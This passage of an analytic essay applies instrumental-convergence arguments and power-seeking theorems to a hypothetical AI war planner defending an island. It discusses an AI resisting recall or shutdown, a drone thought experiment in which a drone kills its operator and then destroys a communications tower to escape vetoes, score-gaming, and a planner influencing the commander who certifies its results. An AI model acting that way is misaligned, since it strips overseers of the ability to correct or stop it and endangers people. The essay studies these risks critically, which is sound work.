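Removing the enemy's threats works much like destroying capabilities, but it covers more. Red's leaders are a threat because they can order another attack, and a country that might join Red is a threat even if it hasn't attacked. The subgoal helps in simple cases such as clearing mines before a convoy sails. It backfires when the mission requires cooperation from the same people who threaten it.

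Omohundro expects a system to protect itself against breakdown by hardening its equipment, storing its data redundantly, spreading itself over several places and copying itself. Armed forces already do much of this for their command networks, and few people would object if a planner recommended it. This protection matters more when more planning remains. Over 90 days Blue will have to revise its plan each time Red does something unexpected, so it could lose the island if it loses the planner. In a hostage rescue, there may be no planning left to do once the helicopters have taken off.

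Recall is the most worrying case. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop its roboticist permanently if he is likely to keep trying to unplug it. It would also resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. For the island planner, an order to stand down corresponds to being unplugged, and an order to defend something else corresponds to the change to checkers. Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown, but this reasoning does not depend on the results.

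The case for a planner resisting its commander assumes that the commander is only an obstacle. A commander who overrules the planner may know that the missile battery is a decoy, or that the port has silted up. If such corrections prevent more failures than they cause, blocking them lowers the planner's score. The planner also needs people to carry out its plans. An evacuation planner that shut out its commander would probably end up with no aircraft. So even a system that pursues only its assigned objective can have good reason to preserve its own side's authority, at least while it depends on that side for information or labour.

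### Hamilton's drone

The best-known story of a weapon removing a threat posed by its own side comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023 and later called it a thought experiment. No drone did what he described, in the air or in simulation.

DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) quotes his account of a simulation in which trainers taught a drone to find surface-to-air missile sites and gave it points for destroying them. Sometimes the operator told it not to strike a site it had correctly identified. The drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from its objective. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back.

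The society said in a correction added on 2 June that Hamilton had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force said that it had conducted no such simulations, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). But Hamilton still called the killing of the operator a "plausible outcome", as Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* notes.

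The story works as an argument, with the same structure as Omohundro's chess robot, but it isn't evidence about how drones behave. Suppose, in an invented example, that there are ten missile sites worth one point each and the operator vetoes three. An obedient drone scores 7, while one that kills the operator scores 10. If the trainers deduct five points for killing the operator, that option scores 5, which is less than obeying. But destroying the tower still scores 10 because it has no penalty.

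The story relies on five of the six premises. The single-objective premise is the plainest, since the drone earns points for destroying missile sites, and neither the operator's life nor the tower counts until someone adds it to the score. The usefulness premise appears in a narrow form, because silencing the operator has to raise the score. It does so only if the drone may fire when it hears nothing. If the drone needed approval before every shot, killing the operator would stop it from scoring. The story therefore assumes that the drone holds fire when the operator refuses permission but can otherwise fire without approval, which is an odd way to design a weapon.

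The story also includes the freedom-of-action premise, because the drone can fire at its own side. It includes the net-gain premise too, because nobody takes over from the dead operator, shuts the drone down or shoots it down before it has collected the extra points. The story does not need the no-stopping-point premise, because three more points are enough reason for the drone to kill its operator.

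The story is less plausible for the kind of drone Hamilton described than for a capable planner. A program that learns by trial and error repeats whatever has earned it points, so it would first have to stumble on killing the operator during training. That could happen only if somebody had included the operator and the tower in the simulation as things a missile could destroy, and had made the vetoes stop when they were gone. A system that plans ahead with a good model of its chain of command would not need to discover the tactic by accident.

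Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop were sceptical. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think it could have happened as described, and said the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had helped to develop Pentagon policy on such weapons, said that learning systems often surprise people by taking their directions literally or finding a hack in the scoring, but rarely by understanding their situation and turning on a controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose.

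Scharre's distinction matters less than it may seem. Hamilton's drone, like the Tetris program, exploits a gap in its scoring, and neither needs to be hostile to do so. The drone must know more to find the gap, though. The Tetris program only had to press pause, while the drone has to understand something about where the operator's veto comes from to cut it off at the tower.

### A planner that does not care whether it survives

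The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* argues almost the opposite, that AI is dangerous in war because it does not care about self-preservation. People fight to survive, and their desire to survive "opens the door for diplomacy and conflict resolution". A machine without that desire may not look for a way out of the conflict. The article cites wargames in which AI models escalated more readily than people do.

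This is largely consistent with the idea that a planner would protect itself, provided that survival is a subgoal and not a final goal. The island planner has a reason to keep its servers running until day 90, but none on day 91. On day 89 it might recommend a plan that draws Red's last missiles onto its own data centre, if that would save the garrison. A planner could protect itself while that was useful and sacrifice itself when that was more useful, and it would treat Blue's soldiers the same way.

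The two views do conflict over bargaining. Omohundro expects defeated military systems to accept changes to their goals that preserve part of the original, because the alternative is complete destruction. This would be a negotiated surrender, and it requires no fear of death. Which prediction is right depends on the objective. A planner that earned credit for every district still in Blue's hands could keep some of that credit by negotiating, but the island order gives no partial credit. If Red offered to let the garrison go home in return for the island, accepting would score 0, while fighting on with a 1% chance of success would have an expected score of 0.01, so the planner would fight on.

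The Strategist's article also gives only part of the reason people make peace. Governments whose leaders are in no personal danger still end wars when the losses grow too great, as Clausewitz's account would predict. The island planner has nothing else to lose, and a survival instinct would give it only one such thing, possibly a bad one. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, imagines a conscious AI that considers itself so precious that it sees any human activity as hostile, and self-preservation would be unlikely to make such a system more diplomatic.

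Compagnoni derives self-defence from consciousness, using Marvin Minsky's suggestion that free will develops out of a primitive defence mechanism. The instrumental argument requires neither. Compagnoni also considers a more hopeful possibility, in which two perfectly rational AI commanders compare their forces, calculate who would win and skip the battle. Clausewitz had discussed such a "war by algebra" and rejected it because of human passion. Removing passion would not be enough, though, because the losing commander must also prefer an early concession to a small chance of victory, and a commander given the island order would not.

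### Six war aims

The table applies the three subgoals to six war aims. "Helps" means that pursuing the subgoal to a moderate degree raises the chance of success, if we don't fully account for how others will react.

| War aim | Destroying the adversary's capabilities | Taking territory and resources | Removing threats to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an island | Helps, up to the point where Red cannot land enough troops | Helps if it provides bases; hurts if it draws troops off the island | Helps; recall becomes a growing share of the remaining risk |
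| Evacuating civilians | Helps against forces that can hit the route; wider strikes may close it | An airfield or road, for a few days | Helps, though a local truce may do better |
| Rescuing hostages | Helps during the raid; earlier strikes warn the captors | Almost no use beyond the building and the way out | Risky, because the captors can kill the hostages first |
| Enforcing a ceasefire | Hurts if it disarms one side only; helps if both agree to give up heavy weapons | A buffer zone helps if both sides accept it; seizing land breaks the ceasefire | Helps against rogue units; hurts if it kills leaders who can order a halt |
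| Deterring an attack | Usually hurts, because it gives the adversary a reason to strike first | Forward bases may help; seizing them may start the war | Protecting Blue's own forces helps; attacking the adversary's leaders does not |
| Obtaining a signed treaty | Helps while it raises the price of refusing | Helps as something to hand back | Hurts if it removes the people who can sign or make others comply |

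Some use of each subgoal helps with nearly every aim, and the premise is most secure if it claims only that. It is much harder to defend if it also claims that more destruction, more land and fewer possible opponents keep raising the chance of success. For example, a hostage rescue needs a few minutes of very precise violence, and a month of bombing beforehand would probably get the hostages killed.

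The aims also differ in how much they require of the adversary. Blue can hold its island whether Red is unwilling or unable to invade. A ceasefire or a treaty requires the adversary to act, for example by restraining its troops or signing a document, and deterrence in the ordinary sense requires it to decide against an attack. The three subgoals work mainly by reducing what other people can do, so they suit aims that can be met by leaving the adversary unable to act, but they start to interfere with aims that depend on what it decides.

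The wording of a deterrence order can determine whether a planner starts a war. Suppose Blue's planner is ordered to ensure that Red does not attack before day 90, and there is a 10% chance that Red will attack if Blue waits. A surprise strike on Red's missiles satisfies the order if it disarms Red completely. If it fails, assume that Red fires whatever it has left. The strike is then better than waiting only if it has a greater than 90% chance of disarming Red completely. A planner that estimated the chance to be that high would start a war to satisfy an order meant to prevent one. An order to keep Red from *wanting* to attack would rule out the strike, but it is far harder to score.

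Six aims can't establish what holds for most war objectives. The theorems about power-seeking define "most" using assumptions about how goals are distributed, and nobody has such a distribution for wars. Someone could make the premise look strong by adding twenty kinds of territorial defence to the table, or weak by adding twenty kinds of peacekeeping.

### A treaty needs someone to sign it

A strategy for the last aim in the table can destroy something the aim depends on. In Clausewitz's account, breaking the enemy's will means forcing its government and allies to sign a peace, or its people to submit. If the objective is a signed treaty, submission isn't enough. Someone must have the authority to sign, and soldiers and officials must obey that person afterwards for the treaty to achieve anything. Plan D's strikes on Red's national command improve the odds of holding the island, but they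 could leave Blue with nobody to negotiate with.

Something similar happened in the war against Iran. On 1 March, the second day of the strikes, Trump said that Iran's leaders wanted to talk and that he had agreed. Daily Sabah's *Trump says he ‘will be talking’ to Iran’s leaders amid strikes* also quotes him saying that "most of those people are gone", referring to the Iranians who had taken part in earlier talks. On 20 March, with strikes still targeting Iranian officials, he said there were no leaders left to talk to about the war (Slattery and Holland, 2026).

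Iran still had a president, Masoud Pezeshkian, who signed a memorandum with Trump in June, according to RFE/RL's *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*. The memorandum called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, waived sanctions, and gave the two sides 60 days to reach a final agreement, according to ABC7's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Killing much of Iran's leadership therefore did not prevent an initial deal. The sequence of events doesn't show whether the strikes pushed Iran towards signing or delayed it by removing people who could have negotiated sooner.

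Signing did not end the fighting either. Jewish Insider's *Trump reiterates threat to ‘finish the job’ amid continued strikes against Iran* (2026) reported that on 8 July, three weeks after the signing, Trump called the ceasefire "over" amid renewed American strikes, but denied that they meant a return to war. Clausewitz accepted that fighting can resume after a peace, but he thought a peace still achieves something because the many people inclined towards it turn away from resistance. A planner ordered only to obtain a signature would have no reason to take their resistance into account. It could recommend killing everyone who refused to sign until someone agreed, even if no soldier in the country would obey that person.

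## What the theorems about power-seeking show

Several researchers have tried to prove general results about which subgoals agents would pursue. They describe an agent mathematically, assume as little as possible about its goal, and work out what it would probably do. None of their models represents a war, but a result that held for nearly any goal would also hold for nearly any war objective. The usefulness premise would then no longer depend on the choice of examples.

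### Neutral territory as a region that does not count

To support their claim that rational agents tend to seize all available resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region and decides which of its resources to use there. The action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

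U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region *i*. If Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens in region *i*, the agent is indifferent to that region and has no reason to act there except to get resources for use elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns every resource it uses, plus extra. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, then every optimal strategy draws new resources from that region. A further theorem shows that if the agent cares somewhat about the region, but the region's state can change its utility by at most Δ, the agent still draws on the region whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

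The neutral country with the port looks like such a region, because the island order gives it no weight. Leaving plan D aside, Blue's highest probability of holding the island is 0.90 without the port and 0.94 with it. The model is deterministic, so this treats that probability as the utility of the island region. If Blue added a term worth at most 0.03 for the neutral country's sovereignty, the gain of 0.04 would still outweigh it. With a term worth 0.05, the theorem would no longer guarantee anything.

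But "drawing resources" includes leasing a port as well as seizing it by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent will trade as long as it gains more from trade than from force. They expect force to become the better option once the agent is much stronger than its potential trading partners, but that claim about relative strength is not part of the theorem.

Of the model's other assumptions, counting only the final state suits the island order well, but independence between regions suits it badly. In the model, events in one region can affect another only through the agent's pool of resources, so the neutral country's navy can never come to the island in response to Blue's invasion. Other agents exist only as predictable parts of a region. Fighting also tends to use up resources permanently. If Blue loses one landing ship in taking the port, the operation is not strictly a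 cheap lunch, because capturing the port does not return the ship.

A toy example in the same paper shows that giving a region weight in an agent's utility function doesn't necessarily protect it. Each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy or spend energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. It burns nearly everything in a region with zero weight, provided there are enough 0s to improve elsewhere. In a region with positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 and burns the others or turns them into 1s. A war planner rewarded for order in the neutral country might likewise recommend occupying it to impose order.

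Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the main result plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his grinding coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. He adds that the designers choose the weights and could give a large one to the region where people live. The toy example partly answers this, because a large weight leads the agent to interfere heavily in the region, which people might not like. The objection is also much weaker in the war case, because Blue has already chosen the weights, and the island order sets every weight except the island's to zero. Thorstad's suggestion is still good advice for future orders.

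### Counting goals

Most later theorems build on a model that Turner, Smith and colleagues set out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, and an optimal policy collects the highest discounted total. They define the power of a state *s* as

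POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the better of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

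The theorems show that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions, in an unusual sense of the word. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, form every version that rearranges its rewards among the states, and count the versions for which each choice is optimal. Suppose Blue must decide whether to destroy Red's government. Destroying it leads to one end state, a collapsed Red. Waiting leaves two within reach, a treaty with that government or a long armed truce. A reward function that gives 1 to one end state and 0 to the others has three versions, and waiting is optimal for two of them.

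The proof relies on symmetry. If the larger set of end states contains a copy of the smaller one, then any reward function that favors the smaller set can be turned into one that favors the larger set by swapping the rewards between matching states. At least as many reward functions therefore favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which many models represent as a dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal in the long run to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

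The theorem's result depends on how finely we describe the aftermath of a strike. On the count above, the result seems to favor leaving Red's government alone. If we instead divide the aftermath into occupation, partition and a new government, the strike leads to three end states, against two for waiting, and is optimal for three versions out of five, even though nothing about the war itself has changed.

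Thorstad bases an objection on this weakness. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so designers could neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it that Dreamland exists. A natural reply is that an agent interested in the outside world would value every dream state about as much as being off. That seems right, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the counting argument was meant to avoid such assumptions.

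Even within the model, an optimal agent doesn't always move towards more power. Turner and colleagues give an example with random rewards in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move towards less power is optimal two times out of three. The more powerful state gives access to an extra end state, but it is a detour for an agent whose goal is one of the others. Seizing a port in case it proves useful may be a similar detour for a force that could sail straight to the island.

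The theorems cover optimal behaviour in environments where the agent can see the full state, which commanders seldom can. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower other agents. They conjecture that agents with a long horizon would accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment, but the theorems do not prove this.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

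Tarsney uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of at least three outcomes. Every complete plan gives each outcome some probability, and he calls these probabilities, taken together, a lottery. The agent's power is roughly the size of the set of lotteries it can choose from at its position in the tree.

He then considers an agent whose utility function is drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions some probability, and give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if, for every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it does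 so with probability 1.

| Kind of power | When one position gives more power than another | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | Starting from any lottery the other offers, it allows a small shift in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It would meet the inclusion condition if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak only |
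| Permuted interiority | It would meet the interiority condition if some outcomes swapped labels | Strict, not absolute |

The results in the top two rows hold because an agent with extra lotteries can still choose what it would have chosen anyway, so it can't do worse. Under interiority it can also move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it always gains. Neither proof relies on counting relabelled goals, so Dreamland doesn't undermine them. Both also apply when the agent's goal is known. For example, if Blue gets a free satellite photograph of Red's harbours, the island planner can ignore it and lose nothing, or use it and perhaps do better.

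The result is weaker when it depends on swapping the labels of outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are that Blue holds the island, that Blue and Red share it, and that Red holds it. One position offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), with probabilities in that order. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two labels turns the first position's lottery into one of the second position's two options, so the second position has more power in the permuted sense. But an agent that prefers Blue holding the island to sharing it does better with the first position. A random agent is equally likely to have this preference or the opposite one. The island planner gets nothing for sharing, so it always takes the first position.

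Destroying Red's government satisfies neither inclusion nor interiority. Afterwards, Blue can't reach a settlement with that government at any probability. Blue may gain outcomes that were previously out of reach, such as a successor that gives up its claim to the island, but neither the set of lotteries available before nor the set available after contains the other. Having bombers that could reach Red's capital, by contrast, adds options without removing any as long as nobody reacts to them, because Blue can leave them on the ground. So the inclusion result is a better argument for acquiring the means to destroy a government than for using them.

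A better measure would not close the gap. Tarsney proves that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and still predict, for every distribution he allows, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof can be adapted to four outcomes: Blue keeps the island by treaty, by truce or by total victory, or it loses the island. In the first position, Blue can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. A planner ordered to keep the island is certain to succeed in the first position, by ruling out the loss, but has at most a 5/6 chance in the second. A planner ordered to win a total victory has at most a 1/3 chance in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please. We can't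 predict which position an unknown agent would prefer without knowing which kind is more common, but we can predict the planner's preference from its order.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that for an agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Gaining such power can also justify large risks. Suppose Blue would hold the island with probability 0.80 by defending it. The planner would accept up to a 20% risk of losing the island outright to gain the power to hold it with certainty. It would accept a risk of less than 5% to reach a position where Blue would hold the island with probability 0.84, since 0.80 / 0.84 ≈ 0.95.

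Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more power is risky. Two rivals of similar strength seldom have such power within reach. A great power at war with a small neighbour may come closer to it, at least for outcomes that force can settle, and convergence may then be more informative.

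An agent can gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could have any topping by asking, and so all of them have absolute power at once. He leaves open when seeking power requires disempowering others, but suggests that it does to some extent when agents want different things and won't give way. Blue and Red fit that description, since Blue can keep the island only if Red can't take it. The neutral country doesn't want the island, so this argument gives Blue no reason to weaken that country.

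### Random goals and small biases

Gallow also assumes that the agent's goal is random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In his model, how well each possible world satisfies the agent's desires is an independent random quantity, with the same average for every world and equal chances of falling above or below that average. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With *n* acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. An agent with random desires would therefore have at least a 12.5% chance of choosing plan A from plans A to D, whereas the island planner would never choose it.

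Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, provided the random quantities follow the same normal distribution. He measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds an act might lead to. If only the fate of the island mattered, plan D would score √(0.97² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.97 and plan A would score √(0.80² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.82, so D would leave less to chance. But Gallow's worlds also include details such as who governs Red afterwards, and bombing a capital makes almost everything except the island's future less predictable. If D's 0.97 were spread evenly over ten different aftermaths, its score would drop to about 0.31.

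An agent with random desires is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow shows that this bias can work against self-preservation. In one example, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. With random desires, it is much more likely to play, because playing may lead to many more decisions. A planner with this bias might prefer continuing a war to accepting a ceasefire because the war would give it more decisions to make, even if the war put its own servers at risk.

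The remaining bias is towards keeping one's desires. An agent that keeps them can later choose whichever of two outcomes it now prefers, whereas an agent whose desires change may choose the other. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow thinks that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, the general claim that power is useful is true by definition. Cost-free birthday candles would be useful in the same sense, but nobody fears robots that have them. Tarsney replies that an elementary result can still matter. If a position is better in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some risk to reach it, and most real gains in power carry risks. Gallow also points out that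 "more likely" doesn't mean "likely", and Tarsney answers that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be worrying enough. That answer is more convincing as a reason to worry about catastrophe than as a forecast of what a staff tool will recommend.

Part of their disagreement comes from how they describe outcomes. Gallow thinks real agents can care about how a result comes about, so two acts never lead to the same world, and the options that follow one act can't include those that follow the other. Tarsney allows different paths to end in the same outcome. The island order fits Tarsney's description better, because holding the island by treaty scores the same as holding it by bombing. Gallow's method would give an agent exactly this goal with probability zero, because the desires it draws never rank two worlds equally, while the island order ranks almost all of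 them equally.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that other writers often run together, and they are close to the three strengths of conclusion. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The military equivalent of the last claim might be that success would destroy Red as a state and deprive neutral countries of whatever Blue had found useful.

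Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because agents may value other things more, as Thorstad's remark about not robbing a bank illustrates. He thinks the catastrophic version requires showing that agents would sacrifice nearly everything else for power. On his reading, Turner and colleagues show only that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and give no extended argument that this leads to seizing resources. This is a fair criticism of how much weight people put on the theorems, though Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

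Tarsney again gives the best defence of the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, and he concedes that no ranking could then be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Such preferences would then make behaviour harder to predict without removing the overall tendency to seek power. This argument works only if we are that ignorant, and Thorstad thinks we aren't, because people train AI systems with some care and recent ones understand a good deal of morality.

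The step to the catastrophic version is harder to defend. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the objection, and they point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least a modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Tarsney's discussion of near-absolute power comes closest to a reply. If an agent can get such power easily, a modest weight on other people's welfare may not be enough to restrain it. Under the single-objective premise, a war planner gives other people's welfare no weight at all, so the example of states fits the government that gives the order better than the planner that receives it.

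### When the objective is known

Turner and colleagues point out that their results also hold when the reward function is known. In that case, the results concern relabelled versions of that function. One relabelled version of the island order rewards Blue for losing the island. Thorstad's example shows why counting such versions reveals little about an actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. An agent with the two values swapped would favour robbing her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the versions that favour crime, but none of this makes Thorstad any more likely to rob her.

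His point is even stronger for a war planner, because users choose its objective and write it down. They can check its incentives by listing the available plans, estimating each plan's chance of success under the order and looking at what the best plans contain. The table of plans A to D does this with invented numbers. If real estimates looked like those, the planner would have a reason to bomb Red's capital even if agents with random goals had no tendency to do such things. If bombing the capital lowered the chance of holding the island, a proof that most agents seek power wouldn't make it a better plan. So the theorems neither prove nor refute the military case, which depends on uncertain facts about Red, the neutral country and the fighting. Averaging over goals doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

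Someone who has to predict a planner's behavior before it receives an order, such as a company that sells the same planner to forty governments, doesn't know its objective. Even so, war objectives differ greatly from random goals. Tarsney's distributions treat all outcomes alike, so losing an island would be as likely an aim as keeping it, but no government orders its planner to lose. Nearly all real orders set the planner against an adversary, so weakening that adversary may be useful more often than the theorems suggest. Many orders also require the adversary's consent, which could make weakening it useful less often. Only a survey of actual orders could show which effect is larger.

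The theorems would also matter more if the planner had acquired goals in training that nobody had written down. Blue's staff could then read the order and still not know what goals the system had. Tarsney and Gallow set out to analyse this situation.

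## Whether a limited war aim stops the argument

The order to hold the island already has limits. It covers one place, expires after 90 days, and does not require Red's defeat. The planner still ranks plan D first, so either these are the wrong kind of limit or limiting a war aim helps less than one might expect.

A government can limit an aim by naming a place, setting a date, accepting a chance of success below the highest available, or counting certain unwanted effects against success. Naming a place is the weakest of these limits because it fixes where Blue needs the result but not where Blue may act to get it. Everything that plans B, C and D add to the island's defence happens elsewhere. Confining Blue's forces to the island would rule out those additions, but it would limit the means and leave the aim unchanged.

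### The last few percentage points

Like Soares's broom, an AI with a modest goal can keep trying to become more certain that it has succeeded. The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips keeps recounting them because its memory of making them may be false. Bostrom calls the outcome infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes this as an AI turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal at everyone else's expense.

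The argument depends on whether the AI can act on what it learns from a recount. Suppose it is 99% sure that it has made exactly a million paperclips and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one short. If it can recount them and make the missing one, its chance of having exactly a million rises from 99% to nearly 100%. If the machine that bends the wire has broken for good, the AI could still find out whether it had succeeded, but its chance of success would stay at 99%.

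Until day 90, the island planner can nearly always act on what it learns. If scouts find Red commandos on the north shore, the garrison can try to remove them. Most of the planner's uncertainty is also about the future rather than the count. Plan A fails one time in five, so the planner is trying to reduce a risk that any commander would care about, whereas Bostrom's AI is trying to rule out false memories. In this respect, the certainty argument is more convincing for war than for paperclips.

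The argument stops once day 90 has passed, because nothing anyone does afterwards can change whether Blue held the island at the deadline. If the planner is 98% sure that Blue held it, its expected score is 0.98 whether or not it chooses to investigate, since an investigation could change its estimate but not the outcome. It therefore has no reason to gather resources for more checks. This assumes that the score depends on what happened and not on somebody's report of it. If the score depends on a commander certifying the result on day 95, the planner could gain during the extra five days by influencing the commander or the evidence the commander sees.

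After the deadline every plan scores the same, so the planner has no reason either to keep fighting or to stop. It would not recall aircraft or hand back the port. A government that wants the war to end on day 90 has to order that separately.

The end date also affects how the planner behaves before it. Suppose Blue has 900 interceptor missiles. Any that remain on day 91 are worth nothing to the planner, so it would fire two at every incoming missile where a careful officer would fire one, and leave the island without air defence the next morning. Blue could renew the order every 90 days. If it scores each period separately, the planner will leave the island undefended at the end of each one. If it adds up the scores, the planner will protect the island's future, but its objective will then be effectively open-ended, and captured territory will have years in which to become useful.

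A date can sometimes stop escalation early. Suppose Red can invade only by sea and the crossing takes three days. If Red's fleet is still in harbour on day 88, no invasion can arrive in time and bombing the capital adds nothing. If the fleet sails on day 86, anything that might stop it within three days becomes valuable, including measures the planner had ranked low until then. So a deadline works against slow subgoals, such as capturing factories, and may favour fast and drastic ones. (What deadlines do to the choices of real language models is a question for experiments.)

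### Putting a price on deaths

Costs are a more promising limit, because they change what the planner is trying to do. Suppose Blue's staff estimate the deaths each plan would cause on all sides, and engineers change the score to

score = chance of holding the island − *w* × expected deaths in thousands,

where *w* is a weight that someone has to choose. The death tolls below are as fictitious as the chances of success.

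| Plan | Chance of success | Expected deaths | *w* = 0.0001 | *w* = 0.001 | *w* = 0.005 | *w* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.7998 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.760 |
| B | 0.90 | 10,000 | 0.8990 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.94 | 25,000 | 0.9375 | 0.915 | 0.815 | 0.440 |
| D | 0.97 | 300,000 | 0.9400 | 0.670 | −0.530 | −5.030 |
| Choice | | | D | C | B | A |

The same optimizer picks four different plans. The weights are easier to judge when expressed as the number of deaths that would count as much as losing the island. That number is a million at a weight of 0.001 and 50,000 at 0.02.

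Moving from C to D adds 275,000 deaths for a gain of 0.03, so the planner chooses D only if the island is worth more than about 9.2 million deaths. It switches from C to B once the island is worth fewer than 375,000 deaths, and from B to A below 80,000. Hardly any government would value an island above nine million lives, so even a careless estimate rules out D. The choice between A, B and C is much harder, because a government could defend values above or below either of these lower thresholds.

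Counting deaths against a plan therefore weakens the strongest conclusion more than the milder ones. With any positive weight on deaths, the premise that there is no stopping point fails for steps that kill people. Plan D leaves at most 0.03 to gain, which at a weight of 0.0001 justifies at most 300,000 further deaths. But the planner will still destroy the missile bases unless the weight is high.

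It is not obvious who should set the weight. Under NATO doctrine the political authority supplies the end state, but a description of acceptable conditions doesn't include how many lives an island is worth. Politicians also have a good reason not to publish a number, since Red would then know how many deaths would make Blue give up. If they don't supply one, it may come from a staff officer filling in a form or an engineer who chose the default years earlier, and leaving the field empty amounts to a weight of zero.

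Blue could try to infer the weight from its commanders' past decisions. A commander who chose B when A and C were available acted as if the island were worth between 80,000 and 375,000 deaths. That range is wide, and the commander may have chosen B for reasons unrelated to deaths.

The choice of whose deaths to count can matter as much as the weight. Suppose Blue's own deaths under plans A to D are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and the score counts only those. At a weight of 0.005, the planner now chooses D instead of B, and even at 0.02 it chooses C.

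Very different risks can also have the same expected toll, and so get the same score. For plan D, 300,000 might mean roughly that many deaths for certain, or a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 30 million people. Many governments would not treat the two as equal. The score also depends on the forecast. At a weight of 0.001, the planner rejects D only if its simulation puts the toll above 55,000. An optimizer that compares thousands of plans will tend to find the ones whose deaths the simulation underestimates, because the underestimate improves their scores.

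The planner still has no reason to avoid harms that its objective doesn't penalize. If the objective penalizes deaths but not displacement, the planner could drive a million people out of Red's coastal cities, as long as few of them died on the way. In Russell's terms, the objective now depends on two variables instead of one, and the optimizer can still push all the others to extremes.

### Good enough

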